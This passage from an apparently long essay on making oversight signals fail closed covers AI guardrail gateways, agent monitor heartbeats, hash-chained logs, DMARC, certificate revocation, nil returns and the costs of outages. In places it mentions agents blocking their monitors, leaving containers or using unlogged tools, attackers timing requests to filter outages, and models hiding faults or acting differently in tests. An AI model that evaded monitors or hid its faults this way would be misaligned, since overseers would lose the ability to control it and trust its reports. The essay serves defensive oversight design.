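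Fail-closed defaults are similarly limited, because they protect only the traffic that a filter has been set up to check. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes the filters in a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models. Since version 0.11.0, the gateway by default blocks a request that a filter can't check, instead of letting it through. But the gateway never filters file uploads, whatever the setting, and a filter checks nothing until somebody attaches it to a model, user or team.

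### Separating faults from alarms

The control panel in a conventional fire-alarm circuit sends a small current through a pair of wires that run past all the detectors and end in a resistor. The panel distinguishes a fault from a fire by how much current flows.

| Current | Usual cause | What the panel shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and steady | The wires are intact and no detector has triggered | Normal |
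| Large | A triggered detector is letting more current through | Alarm |
| None | Something has broken the circuit | Fault |

Without the cheap resistor at the end of the line, an intact circuit would carry no current until a detector triggered, so the panel could not distinguish it from a cut one.

An AI check can return "clear", "alarm" or "fault", with the surrounding software treating a missing answer as a fault. Separating alarms from faults is useful even if both block the request, because staff need to investigate the request after an alarm and repair the check after a fault. On some routes, API7's gateway returns a separate error code, `guardrail_unavailable`, when a fault blocks a request. If an administrator has chosen to let unchecked traffic through, the gateway records a reason for the bypass, such as a timeout.

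The gateway's timing statistics label a request "blocked" whether the cause was an outage or harmful content, so operators have to look at a separate error field to tell the two apart. A chart of blocked requests that leaves out this field could make an outage look like a wave of attacks.

After a failed scan, cdot65's plugin can store a substitute result with the severity "CRITICAL", the category "scan-failure" and every specific threat marked as false. The failure would look like an attack on a dashboard that counts critical results, and like a clean scan on one that counts detected threats. As with the error object from Azure's filter, software has to check for the failure explicitly.

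### Making gaps visible

The usual way to detect that a monitor has crashed is a heartbeat, a short message the monitor sends at fixed intervals while running. If the messages stop, a separate system raises an alarm. That system should run on different equipment, since whatever stops the monitor could otherwise stop the alarm too.

The alarm rule needs to tolerate some lost messages. If a monitor sends one heartbeat a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, an alarm on every missed message would produce about 14 false alarms a day. An alarm after three misses in a row would produce about one every two years, and would still reveal an outage within a few minutes. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the three-miss rule would produce false alarms more often than this estimate.

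A program can also keep sending heartbeats while the AI model it relies on returns only errors. A safer check is to send a planted case through the whole system every few minutes and count the heartbeat as received only if the case produces the expected alert.

Heartbeats miss gaps that fall between them. In Theodoro's experiment with agent logs, the relays were down for 15 to 45 seconds at a time, so a heartbeat once a minute could have missed an outage. Numbered entries would have revealed it. If the last entry before a gap is number 412 and the next is 431, 18 records are missing. The system that carries out the agent's actions has to assign the numbers, because a relay could number only the records that reached it.

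Someone who deletes an entry could hide the gap by renumbering the rest. To expose this, each entry can include a hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. If someone removes entry 57, the hash in entry 58 no longer matches the entry before it, and hiding the deletion means rewriting every later entry. The company can guard against such a rewrite by sending the latest entry's number and hash to an outside party every few minutes. The outside copy also reveals deletions at the end of the log, which the chain alone can't show.

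These measures protect records that somebody wrote. An agent that uses a tool with no logging leaves no gap in the numbers.

### Publishing who always signs

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. A genuine sender can add a digital signature or publish a list of the servers that send its mail, but many genuine messages have had neither. A receiver who found no valid signature could therefore conclude little about whether a message was genuine.

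DMARC, an email standard, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish what a failed check should mean. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, issued the current version on 20 May 2026. The owner puts a short record in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names:

```
_dmarc.example.com   "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@example.com"
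```

When a message claims to come from example.com, the receiver looks for a valid signature or an approved server that matches the domain. If it finds neither, it can consult the policy after `p=`, which is one of three that the IETF standard defines.

| Policy | What the owner wants a failed check to mean |
| --- | --- |
| `none` | The owner expresses no preference |
| `quarantine` | The message is suspicious but may be genuine |
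| `reject` | The failure clearly shows that the use of the domain isn't valid |

A failed check is stronger evidence of forgery when the owner signs messages consistently. If 99.9% of genuine messages pass and forgeries always fail, a forgery is 1,000 times as likely to fail as a genuine message, so a failure raises a 50% suspicion of forgery to 99.9%. If only half the genuine messages pass, a forgery is only twice as likely to fail, and the suspicion rises to 67%. Owners can start with a policy of `none` and ask receivers to send reports to a `rua` address. These reports show owners which of their own messages fail. Once they have fixed those, they can switch to a stricter policy.

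Mailing lists and forwarding can interfere with authentication, so some genuine messages fail even when the sender has done everything right. According to Check Point's *DMARC Enforcement Policy Guidance*, the new standard no longer treats `reject` as the goal for every domain, and `quarantine` is generally the better choice for domains with ordinary mailboxes. The new standard also lets owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which helps against a forger who invents an address at payroll.example.com. But DMARC doesn't stop a forger who registers a similar-looking domain and signs its messages correctly.

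AI companies could publish the same kind of policy for content marks, and news agencies could publish one for photographs signed at capture. A provider could list, in machine-readable form, which models mark which types of output and since when.

The idea also works for agents that visit websites. If a company declares that all its agents sign their requests, a website can refuse any unsigned request that names the company as its sender. Requests that name no sender would be unaffected.

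### Revoking web certificates

The web has tested these ideas on a larger scale than any AI system, and its first attempt failed. A website's certificate links the site's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers use the certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. A certificate authority issues each certificate for a fixed period. If someone steals the site's key, the authority can revoke the certificate early, but this protects users only if their browsers receive notice of the revocation.

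For years, browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check a certificate with the authority that issued it while the user was opening the page. They often got no answer. The authorities' servers were sometimes down, and a hotel's Wi-Fi might block all other traffic until the guest logged in through a page whose own certificate had to be checked. Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) reports that about 15% of these checks timed out. Browsers generally ignored a failed check and opened the page, a form of failing open that engineers call "soft-fail".

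To use a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic, for example with a fake Wi-Fi access point, and can then usually block the status check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check worked most of the time but missed close to 100% of the attacks it was meant to stop.

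Failing open is less harmful when an attacker can't make the check fail. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who emails someone a malicious program with a stolen signature. The attacker usually can't block the victim's status check, so even a check that fails open makes the attack much harder.

If browsers had refused to open a page whenever the check failed, each authority's status server would have become a single point of failure for all the sites that used its certificates, and an obvious target for attack. A post on agwa.name describes an outage of Google's own status server. Chrome users didn't notice because Chrome didn't use OCSP, and other browsers were designed to allow connections when they got no proper answer.

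The next idea was to have the website supply the proof. The site's server fetches a signed, dated status from the authority in advance and attaches, or "staples", it to the connection. A certificate extension called Must-Staple requires the browser to refuse the connection if no valid status is attached, so an attacker no longer gains anything by blocking the victim's traffic to the authority. The authority won't sign a new status saying a revoked certificate is valid, so an attacker can only reuse an old status until it expires, typically within days.

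Must-Staple was well designed but hardly used. In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues examined 112.8 million valid certificates in 2018 and found the extension in 29,709, fewer than three in 10,000. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, and its iPhone version didn't.

Chung and colleagues also tested 536 status servers every hour for four months. More than a third had at least one outage, and one two-hour outage affected about 163,000 popular domains. A well-designed web server could have kept using a stored status until the outage ended. But Apache and Nginx, the two popular server programs they tested, both handled stapling incorrectly in some cases, so a site might have sent no status even when a valid one was available. With Must-Staple, that would have made the site unreachable.

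Chrome's developers declined to add the feature. One of them wrote in *Feature request*, a public discussion, that their measurements showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". Let's Encrypt, the authority that had issued nearly all the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 study, dropped the feature in 2025. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* cites poor browser support and web servers that risked serious downtime. Let's Encrypt also announced the end of its OCSP service, mainly because status checks reveal which sites a person visits.

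The more successful solutions don't need a live answer. One is to let certificates expire quickly. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) exempted certificates from revocation if they were valid for no more than ten days, a limit that fell to seven days in March 2026. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). A key stolen at a random point in the certificate's life stays usable for 80 hours on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day certificate. An attacker on the network can't block expiry, since the browser needs only the certificate and a clock to check it.

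The industry accepted this argument. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of ordinary certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. It describes status services as unreliable and browsers' enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". No member voted against it, though five certificate issuers abstained. The shortest certificates are still uncommon. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates lasted 90 days as of July 2026.

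The other solution is to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker then has to block a victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack. Chrome has used such a list for years, but Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that it includes only about 1% of revocations, 35,000 out of 4 million. Google chooses them by hand, so its coverage of the serious cases should be better. Firefox now stores a compressed list of every revocation that appears in public certificate logs, updates it every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. A certificate's absence from a recent, nearly complete list is good evidence that nobody has revoked it.

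An AI agent's permissions could expire in the same way. A company might give an agent access to a payment system for ten minutes at a time and have the monitor renew that access only after examining the agent's recent actions. If the monitor crashes or the agent blocks it, the access expires. If the monitor tries to renew access after five minutes, the agent can keep working through an outage of up to five minutes, much as a website can rely on a stored status.

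### When silence becomes an admission

A company that has found something embarrassing may prefer to publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, outsiders can infer from this silence that the company is withholding bad news.

Suppose an auditor gives every AI company a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but it can't lie. If customers assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, every company with a higher score gains by publishing. The remaining companies then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish, so customers can assume that any silent company has that score.

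This works only if customers know that the company has a score, publishing costs nothing, the company can't lie, and customers notice when a score is missing. Ronald Dye relaxed the first condition in 1985. If customers don't know whether a company has a score, a company with a bad one can stay silent and look the same as one that was never audited.

Let *q* be the probability that a company has no score. Companies with a score publish it if it is above some level *t*, and at that level a company does equally well either way. This means that *t* equals the average score that customers expect from a silent company:

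*t* = [50*q* + (1 − *q*) × (*t* ÷ 100) × (*t* ÷ 2)] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*) × (*t* ÷ 100)]

The solution is *t* = 100√*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*), and the probability that a silent company is hiding a score is 1 − √*q*.

| Chance that a company has no score | Scores that companies withhold | Chance that a silent company is hiding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% |
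| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |

Even a 1% chance that a company was never audited lets companies with the worst 9% of scores hide them. If the chance is 50%, most silent companies have no score to hide, and customers can't tell which ones do. If audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad score also has a reason to avoid being audited. Anthropic's failure to answer Casar's question about agents that left their containers is similarly hard to interpret, because the company may never have counted them.

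### Nil returns and warrant canaries

A regulator can remove this ambiguity by requiring a nil return, a report that a company must file even when it has nothing to report. If a quarterly return doesn't arrive, the regulator knows on the due date that something is wrong.

Disease surveillance shows how to make a report of zero cases informative. In the World Health Organization's polio programme, clinics regularly report the number of children with sudden limb paralysis, even when it is zero. Other illnesses also cause such paralysis, so a working system should find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a region reports fewer, its clinics are probably missing cases.

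An AI company could likewise state in its return how many transcripts it searched, how it searched them, what share of planted cases it missed and how many minor incidents it found. If a large developer reported no minor incidents for a year, a regulator would have reason to doubt the search. Without these details, a company that never looked could honestly report "none", so the return would be as ambiguous as silence.

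How much a nil return shows also depends on the reporting threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Had California required nil returns, OpenAI could have truthfully filed one for the period that included the break-in. The brief recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and specifying which data developers must preserve. Those changes would make a nil return much more informative.

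A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that a company has received no secret government demand for data. If the company receives one, it may be forbidden to say so. It stops publishing the statement instead, and readers can infer that a demand may have arrived. The legal theory is that a court can more easily order a company to stay silent than to publish a lie.

Riseup, an email provider for activists, failed to renew its warrant canary in late 2016, and users suspected a secret order. In February 2017, it confirmed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, which concerned an extortion ring and a ransomware operation. Riseup then narrowed the canary, because the old version was so broad that a fairly ordinary warrant looked like a threat to every user.

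Canaries also lapse because staff forget them or lawyers advise against them. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of receiving a secret order in a given quarter. If its canary lapses in 90% of quarters with an order and 3% of quarters without one, a lapse has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of an order from 1% to 23%. A fixed publication date and a narrow statement would reduce accidental lapses, making any lapse stronger evidence of an order.

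AI evaluators could use the same device. If its agreements allowed this, METR could publish a monthly statement that every participating company was still giving it the agreed access, so that no company could withdraw unnoticed.

### What failing closed costs

A filter that fails closed blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones whenever it is down. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter is down 0.1% of the time. About 1,000 requests a day arrive during outages, and nearly all of them are harmless. Failing closed blocks them all, while failing open lets through an average of one harmful request every ten days.

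Failing closed therefore blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is justified if the harm is usable instructions for a biological weapon, but not if it is an insult. If the filter misses 10% of the harmful requests it examines, about ten get through every day while it is working normally. Improving the filter would then prevent far more harm than making it fail closed during outages.

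This calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at random times. But an attacker can detect an outage by resending a harmless test message that the filter normally blocks until it gets through. The table shows how the trade-off changes if some of the 100 harmful requests a day come from people who wait for an outage.

| Harmful requests timed to outages | Harmful requests passed per day if the filter fails open | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped if it fails closed |
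| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | About 10,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 | About 910 |
| 10% | 10.1 | About 99 |
| All | 100 | About 10 |

If one attacker in ten waits for an outage, a filter that fails open lets through 100 times as much harm as it would if none waited, even though it is down no more often. As with checks for revoked certificates, average uptime is a poor measure of protection against someone who can choose when to attack.

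Attackers who can cause an outage are a problem for both designs. If they take the filter down for an hour a day, failing open lets through everything they send in that hour, and failing closed blocks about 42,000 harmless requests.

An outage should be distinguished from a request that the filter can't process. An attacker may send text so long that the check times out, or in a format that the filter can't read. Blocking that one request doesn't affect other users, so the system should nearly always fail closed in this case. By default, API7's gateway fails closed on streamed answers that exceed its buffer for checking, but administrators can change a setting to release them unchecked.

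For a real outage, a backup filter is often better than either extreme. Suppose a simpler filter on separate equipment takes over, and it is unavailable 1% of the time. Both filters are then down 0.001% of the time, and the service has to block only about ten requests a day. This assumes the two fail independently. A faulty update sent to both would take them down together.

### Alarm fatigue, overrides and essential services

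Designs that fail closed produce more fault warnings, and people who see too many stop responding. With the overly sensitive heartbeat rule above, staff would get about 430 false alarms a month. Even if one real outage occurred that month, they would have good reason to assume the next alarm was false. In a 2013 alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no clinical response, and it linked alarm problems to dozens of deaths.

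When a monitor goes down, an automatic response is safer than a warning. If the agent's access expires automatically, the system is safe even if nobody notices the warning. Staff still need to know about the outage, but one message for the whole outage will be more useful than one for every blocked request.

When a block interrupts work, somebody will want to override it. Mozilla designed Firefox's error page for a missing stapled status so that users couldn't click past it. That makes sense for a browser, because an ordinary user can't tell an attack from a badly configured website. But a company's engineers may know that the filter is down for maintenance, and without an approved override, they may find a workaround that leaves no record. An override should require a named person and a reason, and expire after about an hour. If engineers use it every day, the filter needs repair.

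Overrides can also outlast the reason for them. API7, for example, warns that earlier versions of its gateway ignored the fail-open setting on two kinds of filter. If the setting was already on, it takes effect after an upgrade, and those filters start to let through content they can't read, although nobody has changed the configuration. A company can catch such changes by periodically switching off the filter in a test environment and checking that requests stop.

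In some services, blocking requests itself does harm, just as shutting down the heating system in Lappeenranta did in freezing weather. Suppose one in 5,000 of the harmless requests blocked in the example comes from someone who urgently needs medical help. Failing closed would then turn away one such person every five days, twice as often as failing open would let a harmful request through. A medical or crisis chatbot should therefore have a third option, such as handing the conversation to a person or showing an emergency number and brief, pre-approved advice.

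A company can treat an agent's actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. During a monitor outage, it might let the agent keep reading files and drafting text, mark that work as unexamined, and hold any payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until they are cleared. This would delay some of the agent's work.

### What no design can close

For each main oversight signal, the table gives a version that fails closed, the drawbacks of that version, and what it would leave unresolved even if it worked perfectly.

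| Signal | Version that fails closed | Main cost | What it can't close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content mark | Named sources sign everything and publish that they do | People with genuine unsigned recordings face more doubt | Generators outside any marking scheme, and forgeries that claim no source |
| Canary string | Evaluators count contamination as "unknown" unless the developer documents a search or the test set was private | Evaluators have to keep writing new questions | Reworded copies, and training on the material behind the questions |
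| Refusal or filter flag | The application shows an answer only after a completed check | Harmless requests fail during outages | Harmful answers that the filter examined and passed |
| Monitor alert | The agent's access expires unless the monitor renews it | Work stops if the monitor is down or slow | Harmful actions that the monitor takes for harmless ones |
| Log entry | Entries are numbered and chained, and an outsider holds the latest hash | Extra storage and some false alarms | Actions that no system logs |
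| Incident report | Companies file regular returns, including nil returns, with details of the search | Staff time, and pressure to search less | Incidents that nobody has found |
| Model's self-report | The report must list obstacles and departures from instructions, and a blank makes it incomplete | Longer reports and some false confessions | Faults that the model doesn't recognise or chooses to hide |
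| Clean evaluation | The verdict is "cannot determine" until the test reaches its stated power, and it expires when the system changes | Slower releases and more testing | Very rare problems, and models that behave differently in tests |
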